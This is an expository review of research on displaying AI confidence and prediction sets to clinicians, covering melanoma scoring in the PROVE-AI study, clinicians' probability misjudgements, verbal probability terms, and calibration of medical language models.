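Showing a classifier's confidence in every label can also make people less accurate if the classifier is poor. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, asked 135 people to identify noisy pictures with 16 possible labels. One group saw only a classifier's top label, without its confidence. The other saw all 16 labels, shaded darker green where the classifier was more confident. With the best of three classifiers, people who saw all the labels had 14% higher odds of a correct final answer. With the worst, which was less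 accurate than people, their odds were 23% lower. The middle classifier made no clear difference.

The worst classifier was also the worst calibrated, so its shading may have misled people, but the experiment can't separate the effect of poor calibration from that of low accuracy. The shaded display made people switch answers more often with the worst classifier and less often with the best, so showing alternatives didn't consistently make people more cautious.

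### Choosing an action from a set

Hullman and colleagues raise a more basic objection to prediction sets. A doctor who has calibrated probabilities and knows how much harm each mistake would do can use statistical decision theory to find the best action, at least when the doctor has no information that the model lacks. A prediction set doesn't show which of its labels are more likely, so there is no single best way to use it to get the best result on average.

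Suppose a clinic has few urgent appointments and considers a delayed melanoma five times as bad as an urgent appointment wasted on a harmless spot. It should offer an urgent appointment when the probability of melanoma is above one in six, or about 17%. With the 12% cut-off from the first example, a patient with naevus at 87% and melanoma at 13% has the set "naevus, melanoma", and so does a patient with naevus at 48% and melanoma at 44%. Only the second patient should get an urgent appointment, but the clinic needs the probabilities to tell the two patients apart.

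A prediction set can also hide a dangerous diagnosis. If melanoma has a probability of 11%, it falls just below the cut-off and the screen shows only "naevus". A clinic that considered a delay twenty times as bad as a wasted appointment would have a threshold of about 5%, so it would want to see this patient urgently. Ordinary conformal prediction treats missing a melanoma the same as missing a harmless keratosis.

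People will read the same prediction set differently. Hullman and colleagues give an example with three possible states, A, B and C, which have probabilities of one half, one third and one sixth before anyone sees a set. Someone who then sees a 95% set containing B and C might divide the 95% between them in proportion to their earlier probabilities, giving 63% for B, 32% for C and 5% for A. Another person might ignore A and treat B and C as equally likely. Both are guessing, because the 95% does not apply to this particular set and the set gives no weights for B and C.

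The value of a long set also depends on the user. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme users: an expert who recognises the true label whenever it is in the set, and a guesser who picks one of the set's labels at random. If a set has ten labels and 95% coverage, the expert is right 95% of the time and the guesser 9.5%. Adding labels to raise coverage would help the expert and harm the guesser. Real doctors are presumably between the two, and closer to the guesser for diseases they have never seen.

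Kiyani and colleagues proved that someone who knows only the prediction set, and wants to limit the worst likely outcome, should choose the action whose worst result across the labels in the set is least bad. In the clinic, this means offering an urgent appointment whenever melanoma is in the set. Hullman and colleagues think such caution may be reasonable for some medical decisions. When appointments are scarce, though, this rule would put the patient at 13% ahead of others who might need the place more, and it does nothing for the patient at 11%.

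They also don't think the objection is a reason to abandon sets. The experiments with inflated scores and anchoring showed that people rarely use probabilities in the ideal way either, so a display with a weaker theoretical basis may still work better for them. One compromise, which neither of the 2024 experiments tested, is to print a calibrated probability beside each label in the set. The clinic could then tell the patients at 13% and 44% apart, but the set would still omit the diagnosis at 11% unless the cut-off were lower for dangerous diseases.

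### Allowing only answers from the set

Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez proposed a stricter design in which users must choose their answer from the prediction set, so they don't have to decide when to trust it. In an image-labelling experiment with 16 labels, they compared this design with one that showed people the set but let them choose any label. According to Hullman and colleagues, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set.

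Restricting users to the prediction set can help because people don't always know when to leave it. Suppose users who are free to choose any label go outside the set for 12 of 100 images and are right 3 times. The restriction guarantees mistakes on those 3 images, but it still improves accuracy overall if users then find the right label for more than 3 of the other 9.

The design therefore depends on a good choice of coverage. If coverage is too low, the set often omits the true label, and the user then cannot choose it. If it is too high, the sets are too long to rule out many mistakes. Straitouri and other colleagues developed a method that searches for the level at which a given expert would be most accurate, but tested it only on simulated experts, as Cresswell and colleagues note. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) extends the approach to decisions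 involving several experts.

Restricting people to the prediction set would have changed few answers in the three-task experiment. People who were free to ignore the sets chose from them 92% to 99% of the time, close to the stated coverage. The restriction could matter more for images unlike the calibration cases, where if the set omits the true label, people can answer correctly only if they are free to choose outside it.

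Restricting doctors to the labels in a prediction set is hard to accept in medicine. A dermatologist who recognises psoriasis can't enter it if the classifier's list contains only seven kinds of lesion, even if coverage was high on the calibration images. A hospital could let doctors choose a label outside the set after giving a reason or asking a colleague. Doctors would then not have to record a diagnosis they know is wrong, but they would also make some of the mistakes that the restriction prevents.

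### Prediction sets and clinicians

Doctors already write down possible diagnoses when they are unsure, so a prediction set may feel familiar to them. Hullman and colleagues describe interviews in which Lu and colleagues found that clinicians would use sets to rule out conditions that make a treatment dangerous and to identify conditions that mean a patient should stay in hospital. Both uses depend on whether the set includes a particular disease, which average coverage does not guarantee.

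A prediction set may also include labels that a specialist finds implausible. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compares sets from three conformal methods with labels that several experts gave the same images of cervical cells. The sets reliably contained the true class, but they often included classes that the experts considered unlikely. A pathologist who sees such a label might waste time on it or lose trust in the rest of the set. A standard coverage test would not reveal this problem because it checks only whether each set contains the true class.

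The two 2024 experiments used members of the public and ordinary photographs or texts, so they can't show how doctors would respond. In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) have since tried the method with physicians who read recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They argue that researchers still need to study how AI advice and its presentation affect doctors' decisions.

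A system can also show nothing when the model is too unsure. Zhang and colleagues suggest this for hard, distorted images with very long prediction sets, where their participants did just as well without AI. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) tested a similar idea by randomly assigning clinicians to see all of an AI's predictions or only some. Hiding some predictions reduced the effect of inaccurate AI on diagnosis and treatment, but it also changed the balance between false alarms and missed conditions. A doctor may take a blank space as a sign that nothing is wrong. A message such as "no reliable prediction for this image" might prevent this, but a hospital would have to test it with its own doctors.

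## A melanoma score shown before biopsy, and how clinicians read probabilities

The skin experiments described so far mostly used stored images, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers. *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)* (Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues, 2023) tested a melanoma program in clinics in New York and New Jersey. It enrolled 435 patients whose dermatologists had already decided to biopsy a suspicious spot. The dermatologists biopsied all 603 lesions in the study regardless of the program's output, and 95 (16%) were melanomas.

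Before seeing the output, the dermatologist estimated the probability of melanoma and rated their confidence in that estimate from 1 to 4. A study member then uploaded a magnified photograph, and the result appeared within a minute. The dermatologist gave a new probability and confidence rating, and said what they would do if they could change the plan. They could still choose a biopsy, short-term monitoring, examination with a special microscope, an adhesive patch test or routine follow-up.

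### A black line among coloured dots

The screen showed the lesion's score as a vertical black line on a horizontal scale rather than as a percentage, with higher scores further to the right. Red dots marked known melanomas and blue dots known benign lesions, all from a 2020 competition that the program had won. Red and blue lines showed how the scores in each group were distributed. A grey line in the centre marked a threshold that 95% of the competition's melanomas had exceeded, and dermatologists could change the percentage to 90%, 85% or 80%. Beside the scale, a map of the lesion highlighted in yellow the areas that had counted towards melanoma.

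The dots showed dermatologists how much the scores of melanomas and benign lesions overlapped, which a bare "84%" doesn't. But a reader could easily mistake the centre of the scale for a 50% probability of melanoma. In the study, only 92 (22%) of the 410 lesions that scored to the right of the centre were melanomas, compared with 3 (1.6%) of the 193 to the left. A lesion just right of the centre was therefore much more likely not to be a melanoma.

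The position of the line is an index, not a probability. Scores from 1 to 10, which some mammography programs use, can cause the same confusion. In an invented example, a program sorts 10,000 screening examinations into ten grades of 1,000 each. Cancer is present in 50 of the women, with 40 of them in grade 10 and 5 in grade 9, so the risk is 4% in grade 10 and 0.5% in grade 9. A doctor who read "9 out of 10" as 90% would overestimate the risk by a factor of 180. The risk in grade 10 is also eight times the risk in grade 9, which a reader could not work out from the scores alone.

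### Better ranking, but a higher average estimate

Marchetti and colleagues used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well the estimates separated melanomas from other lesions. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen other lesion, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

The dermatologists' AUC rose from 0.780 to 0.816 after they saw the score. Pairing each of the 95 melanomas with each of the 508 other lesions gives 48,260 pairs, and the dermatologists put about 1,750 more of them in the right order. The evidence for an improvement is modest (p = 0.042), but the AUC rose for each of the four main dermatologists who had any melanoma patients in the study.

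The program alone reached 0.857, still higher than the dermatologists. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them because the study included only lesions they already considered suspicious, which left out the obviously harmless spots they had already ruled out.

The ranking improved, but the average estimate rose from 20% to 24%, further from the actual melanoma rate of 16% (95 of 603 lesions). The ranking could still improve because the AUC depends only on the order of the estimates. Someone who gives a mole 10% and a melanoma 20% ranks them just as well as someone who gives them 40% and 80%.

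The dermatologists' estimates also spread out after they saw the score. The middle half of the estimates ran from 5% to 20% before and from 2% to 40% afterwards, so dermatologists became surer that some lesions were harmless and more worried about others. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that dermatologists aren't used to estimating the probability of melanoma and trusted the program to different degrees. The display may also have contributed. The black line was right of centre for 68% of the lesions, and anyone who read the centre as 50% would have raised their estimate for most of these. A calibrated percentage beside the scale might have prevented this misreading, but the study didn't test one.

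### What the dermatologists would have done

The dermatologists would have skipped the biopsy for 175 lesions (29%), 4 of which were melanomas. The results varied greatly between doctors.

| Dermatologist | Lesions | Melanomas | Other lesions they would have spared a biopsy | Melanomas they would not have biopsied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 389 | 23 | 141 of 366 | 0 |
| 2 | 91 | 26 | 20 of 65 | 4 |
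| 3 | 56 | 29 | 0 of 27 | 0 |
| 4 | 28 | 0 | 8 of 28 | none to miss |
| 5 | 22 | 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 |
| Six others | 17 | 6 | 2 of 11 | 0 |

One dermatologist accounts for 82% of the biopsies saved, and another for all the missed melanomas. Dermatologists 3 and 5 would still have biopsied every lesion, which was sensible because about half of their lesions were melanomas, compared with only 6% of dermatologist 1's. The score also made one dermatologist clearly more confident and another clearly less confident. Among the five who enrolled the most lesions, three dermatologists' average estimates moved closer to the truth after they saw the score, and two moved further away.

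All four missed melanomas were invasive, meaning they had grown beyond the skin's outer layer. Two of these patients would have had only routine follow-up, one short-term monitoring and one a patch test. The program had placed three of the four on the suspicious side of its threshold. The dermatologist had planned to biopsy these three but then decided against it. Perhaps the score was lower than the doctor had feared, or perhaps being asked "what would you do now?" was enough to prompt a change. The study had no group that answered the question again without seeing the score, so some of the other changes may not be due to the program either.

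The changed plans were also hypothetical. The dermatologists knew that every patient would have a biopsy anyway, so choosing to skip one carried no risk. They might have been more cautious if skipping a biopsy could have left a melanoma to grow.

### How likely must melanoma be to justify a biopsy?

Whether 171 spared biopsies are worth 4 missed melanomas depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose that missing a melanoma is $H$ times as bad as a needless biopsy, and a lesion has a probability $p$ of being a melanoma. Leaving it does an expected harm of $pH$, counted in needless biopsies. Taking the biopsy does an expected harm of $1 - p$, because it is needless if the lesion isn't a melanoma. The biopsy is therefore the better choice when $pH > 1 - p$, or

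$$p > \frac{1}{1 + H}$$

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. A dermatologist who would accept 19 needless biopsies to avoid missing one melanoma has a threshold of 1/20, or 5%. Accepting 49 gives a threshold of 2%, and accepting only 4 gives 20%. Marchetti and colleagues considered thresholds from 2% to 20%.

With a biopsy threshold of 5% melanoma risk, a lesion labelled "benign, 84%" warrants a biopsy, although the label sounds reassuring. If the only alternative is melanoma, the risk of melanoma is 16%, more than three times the threshold. Leaving 100 such lesions would miss 16 melanomas. A 5% threshold treats one missed melanoma as being as bad as 19 needless biopsies, so those 16 would be as bad as 304 needless biopsies, while biopsying all 100 lesions would mean only 84. A calibrated score would have to be above 95% benign before the dermatologist could leave the lesion alone.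 An 84% chance of being benign was average for the lesions in the study, all of which its dermatologists had thought worth a biopsy.

By the same calculation, at a threshold of 5%, the 4 missed melanomas are as bad as 76 needless biopsies. Subtracting these from the 171 spared leaves a net saving of 95, or about 16 per 100 lesions, in line with Marchetti and colleagues' estimate of 15 to 20. The changed plans break even if one missed melanoma is as bad as about 43 needless biopsies, a threshold of 2.3%. For anyone with a lower threshold, taking every biopsy would have been better.

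This result depends heavily on the number of missed melanomas, which was four. With only 95 melanomas in the study, that number could easily have been nine by chance. At the 5% threshold, missing nine would be as bad as doing 171 needless biopsies, which would cancel out the whole saving.

Strictly following the program's threshold would have avoided biopsies of 190 lesions and missed 3 melanomas, slightly better on both measures than the dermatologists' plans. The difference is too small to show that the program should make the decision. Still, the dermatologists treated the threshold much like a yes-or-no answer, choosing a biopsy for 94% of the lesions to the right of it and 22% of those to the left. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns of this tendency, saying that clinicians may ignore uncertainty information that is too complex and read the output simply as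 correct or incorrect.

### Clinicians' own sense of probability

To judge whether a predicted risk is high or low, a doctor needs a rough idea of what is normal. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, found that this idea is often far off. They surveyed 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care. Participants read short cases and estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The table gives their median estimates, with the range supported by research in brackets.

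| Suspected disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, stress test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

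Every estimate was too high, usually starting with the probability participants gave before the test. To separate this error from misreading the test result, Morgan and colleagues worked with odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. For pneumonia, the odds went from 4 (80%) to 19 (95%) after a positive X-ray, so participants multiplied them by about 4.8, while the evidence supports 2.6. Someone who started from 35% and multiplied the odds by 4.8 would have ended at 72%, much nearer the true range than 95%. For urine cultures, participants on average multiplied the odds by the correct factor, 9, and their final estimates were far too high only because their starting estimates were too high.

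With mammograms, by contrast, the average participant didn't lower their estimate at all after a negative result, although the odds should have fallen by at least three quarters.

Participants also answered a textbook question about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. The test for it detects every case but gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 51 would test positive and only one would have the disease, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having it. The median answer was 95%. Participants seem to have mistaken a figure about the test for the patient's probability of disease. People could make the same mistake with a program's overall accuracy.

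*Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports similar overestimates from 414 family physicians in Istanbul, who judged six cases. According to *Effect of Teaching Bayesian Methods*, earlier research mostly showed instead that clinicians change their estimates too little after new information.

More than half of the American participants were still in training, and they had no reference books or calculators. They may also not think in percentages when they treat patients. One told the researchers that estimating the probability of disease "isn't how you do medicine". A wrong percentage also doesn't prove that the treatment was wrong. After a negative X-ray, 73% would still have prescribed antibiotics for the pneumonia case, which may be reasonable even at a probability of 15% if untreated pneumonia is much worse than an unnecessary course of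 antibiotics.

The survey asked participants to estimate probabilities rather than read them from a screen, but it suggests how they might misread one. Suppose a program gives the woman in the mammogram case a calibrated 1% risk of breast cancer. A doctor who believes that such women have a 5% risk will find this reassuring, although 1% is about four times the real average. Printing the average beside the patient's own risk would help. Specialists may need this less, at least for the diseases they specialize in. The dermatologists in PROVE-AI put the average probability of melanoma at 20% before seeing the score, not far above the true 16%.

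### "Likely", "rare" and "high confidence"

Replacing the percentage with a word doesn't remove the problem, because readers turn the word into their own number. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 33 studies, found that the average reading of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% and that of "common" from 34% to 71%. In 10 of the 12 groups asked, most people preferred numbers, alone or with words.

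Those were members of the public, but professionals also disagree. *Communication in radiology* compared radiologists at a cancer centre with the doctors who read their reports. On average, the two groups gave "suggestive of" almost the same rank for certainty (7.8 and 7.6), but individual doctors' rankings varied widely. Each report passes from one radiologist to one doctor, so it can still be misread even when the group averages agree. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one reader who takes "likely" to mean at least 50% and another who takes it to mean at least 75%. Both may use the word consistently and never notice that they disagree about its meaning.

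The meaning of a probability word can also change with the stakes. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean 8%. The researchers suggest that even a 10% chance of an avalanche may seem high to a forecaster. A dermatologist might call a melanoma "likely" at 20% because that is high enough to act on. A colleague who takes "likely" to mean more than 50% would then overestimate the risk.

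Official scales that assign a probability range to each word are of limited help. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarises experiments with the scale used in climate reports. Readers' interpretations of the words often didn't match the scale, and giving them the conversion table improved the match only slightly. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, also observe that people often ignore such tables.

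Even a reader who knows the scale can be misled if its ranges don't fit the decision. On the American intelligence services' scale, which Wintle and colleagues used, "very unlikely" means 5–20%. Melanoma would therefore be "very unlikely" in a lesion with a 16% risk, but a dermatologist with a biopsy threshold of 5% should biopsy it.

Grades such as high, medium and low have the same weakness. If a developer calls any score above 80% "high", the lesion with a score of 84% becomes "benign (confidence: high)", which sounds even safer than the number. Grades work better when their boundaries match the doctor's decisions. For a biopsy, one boundary could be at 5% melanoma risk, with lesions under it labelled something like "below the usual threshold for biopsy".

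Consistent grading can still make reports clearer. *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* examined how radiologists expressed their certainty in reports on suspected appendicitis. In the original reports, 15.5% of the results were indeterminate. Reviewers then graded the wording against fixed levels of certainty, without looking at the scans again, and the share fell to 12.0%, so some of the apparent doubt had come from vague language. However, the study concerned radiologists' own words, so it doesn't show how doctors would respond to a program's grades.

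### Few overrides are not proof of good decisions

Hospitals often judge a decision-support system by how often doctors override it. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors overrode 99.3% of diagnoses with a confidence of 70–79%, but only 1.7% of those with a confidence of 90–99%. The paper describes the 1.7% rate as near-complete clinical acceptance.

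No clinician accepted or overrode any of these diagnoses, however. The researchers had a language model produce diagnoses from 6,689 old hospital records of heart and circulation patients and rate its own confidence. A formula then decided which diagnoses counted as overridden:

$$S = w_c S_{\text{conf}} + w_s S_{\text{sim}} + w_l S_{\text{len}}$$

$S_{\text{conf}}$ is the model's confidence, rescaled to between 0.5 and 1. $S_{\text{sim}}$ measures how similar the diagnosis is to the one in the record, and $S_{\text{len}}$ is 1 if the text has a suitable length and 0.7 if it doesn't. The model rated how clear its explanation was, and this rating determined the weights and the threshold below which a diagnosis counted as overridden. With the highest rating, the weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the threshold was 0.55.

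Because confidence is part of the formula, confident diagnoses were bound to pass more often. A diagnosis with the highest confidence, an unsuitable length and a similarity of only 0.1 to the diagnosis in the record scores 0.5 + 0.03 + 0.14 = 0.67, which passes easily. The 1.7% is therefore very weak evidence of whether confident diagnoses were right, and it doesn't measure whether doctors would trust them.

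The article also contains an arithmetic error. It gives the 1.7% as 390 of 2,298 cases, which would be 17%. The overall total leaves only 40 overrides for this group, so 1.7% is probably correct. Adjusting the system, including the confidence thresholds, lowered the overall override rate from 88% to 33%, which Yu and colleagues present as an improvement. They acknowledge that they still need to compare these results with real doctors' decisions.

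Even if doctors had made the decisions, a low override rate would show only that they accepted most of the diagnoses. Suppose a calibrated program makes 1,000 predictions, each with a score of 95%. It is wrong 50 times, so a perfect doctor would override 5% of its predictions. A doctor who overrides 1.7% of them catches at most 17 of the 50 mistakes.

Researchers have to count right and wrong advice separately to judge reliance. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) did this in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. In their study, 223 dermatologists each rated 24 skin lesions on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant". They then saw an AI's rating, such as "83% malignant", and could change their own. The AI was right about 19 lesions and wrong about 5. The researchers drew each percentage at random from a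 narrow range, so its size did not indicate whether the AI was right.

| First answers | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, dermatologist wrong | 1,384 | 139 | 1,245 |
| AI wrong, dermatologist right | 569 | 487 | 82 |

The dermatologists stuck to their answer in 89% of these disagreements, and the AI had been right in 72% of the cases where they did so. Their accuracy rose only from 64% to 65%, while the AI was right 79% of the time.

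The dermatologists also seem to have yielded to wrong advice more often (14%) than to right advice (10%), but the scoring may explain this. Ratings between 41 and 60 counted as wrong for every lesion, so a dermatologist who moved from 65 to 58 on a malignant lesion went from right to wrong, while one who moved from 35 to 58 was still scored as wrong. Measured by how far their ratings moved, they followed right advice slightly more than wrong advice.

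In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians followed a program's advice more closely. They diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when its suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. An override rate wouldn't separate the cases where the advice helped from those where it did harm. The program didn't display its confidence, but its developers plan to add this.

### Showing clinicians how certain the program is

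Few experiments have varied how a model's certainty is shown to clinicians. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 radiologists, oncologists and other breast-care professionals to classify ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They classified ten images without help, then ten with only the label given by an AI program. In three more rounds of ten, they also saw a probability for each class, and in the last two rounds the program also marked the suspected tumour. The program was 81% accurate.

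Rezaeian and colleagues called a top probability of 90% or more "high confidence" and anything less "low". Compared with the label alone, low scores reduced participants' trust in the program and their agreement with it by a little under 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Participants also took longer to decide. Low scores are supposed to have these effects. High scores raised trust by about 0.1 points, but this could easily be due to chance. The article's summary nevertheless describes the increase as substantial, and Yu and colleagues repeat the claim that high scores boosted trust.

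The effect on accuracy is even less certain. Rezaeian and colleagues report that high scores lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.020), which they attribute to overreliance, and that low scores lowered it by 8.7 points, which was not significant (p = 0.675). For both results to be correct, the margin of error would have to be about thirty times larger for low scores than for high ones. If the two effect sizes were swapped in the article, the margins would be almost equal, and high scores would have lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, a serious loss.

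Even that loss might not be due to the scores. Every participant saw the label alone first and the probabilities later, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. The images with high scores also differed from those participants had judged without a score. A better experiment would show the same images with and without probabilities, in random order.

*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) describes a test in which nine physicians reviewed AI-drawn outlines on spinal scans, with and without information about the AI's uncertainty. With the uncertainty information, they rated their trust at 3.8 out of 5 instead of 3.2 and took 39 seconds per review instead of 45. Trust rose most among the least experienced physicians.

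Physicians may have reviewed outlines faster and trusted the AI more because the uncertainty information directed their attention to the doubtful parts, which would be welcome. But the information may instead have made the AI seem more honest, so that physicians checked less, which would be dangerous. To tell which happened, researchers would need to include outlines with known errors and count how many of those errors physicians corrected with and without the information.

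## Medical answers from language models with stated confidence

A doctor can describe a case to a language model and ask for a diagnosis and a confidence level. The reply might be "Acute appendicitis. Confidence: 95%." A skin classifier produces its percentages by dividing probability among a fixed list of labels. A language model can answer in any words, so no single output is the probability that its answer is right, and developers have to construct one.

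### Three ways to get a number

Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, compared 27 methods from three families.

Some methods calculate confidence from token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before writing each one, it gives every possible token a probability. Developers can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, average them or take the highest. They need access to these probabilities, which the makers of closed models may not provide.

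Other methods measure agreement among repeated answers. The developer asks the model the same question 10 or 20 times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how many answers mean the same thing.

The simplest approach is to ask the model for a percentage. The model generates this number token by token, as it does the diagnosis, and nothing ensures that it matches how often such answers are right. In one variant, the developer asks the model whether its answer is true or false and uses the probability it assigns to "true" as the confidence.

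In an invented example, a young man has stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model answers "acute appendicitis". It gives the word "acute" a probability of 70% and then the word "appendicitis" 60%. When the question is repeated ten times, it answers appendicitis six times, gastroenteritis (an inflamed stomach and bowel) three times and urinary tract infection once. When the doctor asks for its confidence as a percentage, it writes 95%.

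| Method | Confidence in appendicitis |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities multiplied | 42% |
| Token probabilities averaged | 65% |
| Agreement among ten answers | 60% |
| Percentage the model writes | 95% |

The 42% is low partly because it covers only this exact wording and leaves out the probability that the model would write "appendicitis" without "acute". Counting answers by meaning avoids this problem, but ten answers give only a rough figure. By the Wilson formula, six out of ten is compatible with long-run agreement anywhere from 31% to 83%. Even perfect agreement doesn't make an answer right, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

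Ren and colleagues found that no family of methods was best on every dataset. Some methods that prompt the model to state its confidence did well on two collections of doctor–patient conversations, but did much worse than the other families on cases from medical licensing exams.

A diagnosis can also be uncertain because of what the patient hasn't mentioned yet. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a model is told of stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, diagnoses appendicitis with a confidence of 98 and recommends immediate surgery. The patient then mentions watery diarrhoea. To test for this weakness, they revealed each case in steps, from 1% of the information to all of it, and checked whether confidence rose along with accuracy. Their method looks up the typical symptoms of the proposed diagnosis and bases the confidence score on which of them the patient's information supports,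 contradicts or leaves out. On one set of cases, its AUC for separating right from wrong diagnoses was 0.129 higher than the average for 27 other methods. That is a mild test, since the average includes weak methods, but they also report that their method did best on every dataset.

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes a test in which researchers rerun a case after removing the patient's history or replacing the results that confirmed the disease with normal ones. If the model's stated confidence stays high, it doesn't reflect the evidence.

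### Calibration in 2026

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, April 2026) reports results for eight open models that answer questions about medical images. The table shows five of them. Confidence here is the agreement among 20 answers. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
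|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56% | 86% | 32 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65% | 95% | 31 points |
| InternVL3-8B | 62% | 81% | 20 points |
| InternVL3-38B | 55% | 77% | 23 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 47% | 75% | 29 points |

All eight models were overconfident, by 19 to 34 points. Larger models were not reliably better calibrated. From the smallest to the largest Qwen model, accuracy and confidence both rose by about nine points, so the gap stayed the same.

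The percentages that models wrote themselves were generally worse than agreement. Telling a model to reason step by step didn't reliably help, nor did most other changes to the wording of the request. Asking for several guesses, each with its own percentage, helped a little. For models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, it reduced calibration error on open questions from 42 to 36 points.

Correcting the numbers afterwards worked far better. Byun and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits a curve to labelled cases and uses it to convert each stated percentage into a more realistic one. This reduced the same models' error from 42 to 4 points on open questions and from 24 to 4 on closed questions, such as yes-or-no questions. These figures somewhat understate the remaining error. When nearly all of a model's scores are close to 100%, the usual measure has few cases in its other groups, so Byun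 and colleagues prefer a version with equal-sized groups. By that measure, an error of 10 or 11 points remained.

Platt scaling also can't make a score better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because it keeps the answers in the same order. On closed questions, the three models' stated percentages had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.60, so a right answer was barely more likely than a wrong one to have the higher percentage. After Platt scaling, such a model would show roughly its average accuracy beside every answer.

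To improve the ranking, Byun and colleagues added a second signal:

$$s = \sigma(a\,c + b\,h + d)$$

Here $c$ is the original confidence, $h$ estimates how likely it is that the answer has no basis in the image, $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and the developer fits $a$, $b$ and $d$ on labelled cases. To calculate $h$, the system collects ten answers about the original image and ten about a slightly altered copy. This raised the AUC by about 0.05 on average across the eight models but required 20 extra answers per question.

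### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can also retrain the model. In *Just how sure are you?* (June 2026), Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues retrained two small open models, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B. The models answered multiple-choice questions about medical images and rated their confidence on a scale of about ten steps.

For each training question, the researchers collected ten answers and calculated the share that were right. They then penalised the model for the squared distance between its confidence and that share. The penalty rewards honesty. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence $c$, the expected penalty is

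$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$$

which is smallest when $c = p$. They also repeated every question with a black image in place of the real one, and trained the model to lower its confidence by as much as its accuracy fell. A model that is just as sure of its diagnosis without seeing the scan is probably guessing from the wording of the question.

| Model | Question set | Accuracy after training | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
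|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | OmniMedVQA (easiest) | 80.5% | 14.6 points | 18.4 points |
| MedGemma-4B | PMC-VQA | 46.3% | 44.5 points | 9.7 points |
| MedGemma-4B | MedXpertQA (hardest) | 23.4% | 65.6 points | 18.4 points |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | OmniMedVQA (easiest) | 66.0% | 38.1 points | 13.6 points |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | PMC-VQA | 49.0% | 50.4 points | 5.8 points |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | MedXpertQA (hardest) | 19.4% | 79.0 points | 31.4 points |

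After retraining, the average error fell from 41.6 to 15.5 points for MedGemma and from 55.8 to 16.9 for Qwen2-VL. The exception was MedGemma on the easiest set, which also supplied the training questions. There the model became underconfident. It was right 80.5% of the time, but its average confidence was about 64% (72% for right answers and 32% for wrong ones). One likely reason is that the training also pulls every score towards 50%, to keep the model from using only the ends of the scale.

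The ranking on that set improved greatly, with the AUC rising from 0.63 to 0.93. Scores that rank answers well but are too low are easy to correct afterwards. The hardest set is more worrying because the AUC was about 0.5 for both models, so their confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Both teams tested open models with at most 38 billion parameters, so these results don't show how well the leading commercial models are calibrated.

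### What readers infer from the wording

Most people who consult a language model see no percentage and have to judge its confidence from the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this. The 301 participants read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, all now old models, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions were general knowledge and exam questions, few of them medical.

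The models' token probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The ordinary explanations didn't convey this information to readers, whose AUCs were only about 0.59 to 0.60. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

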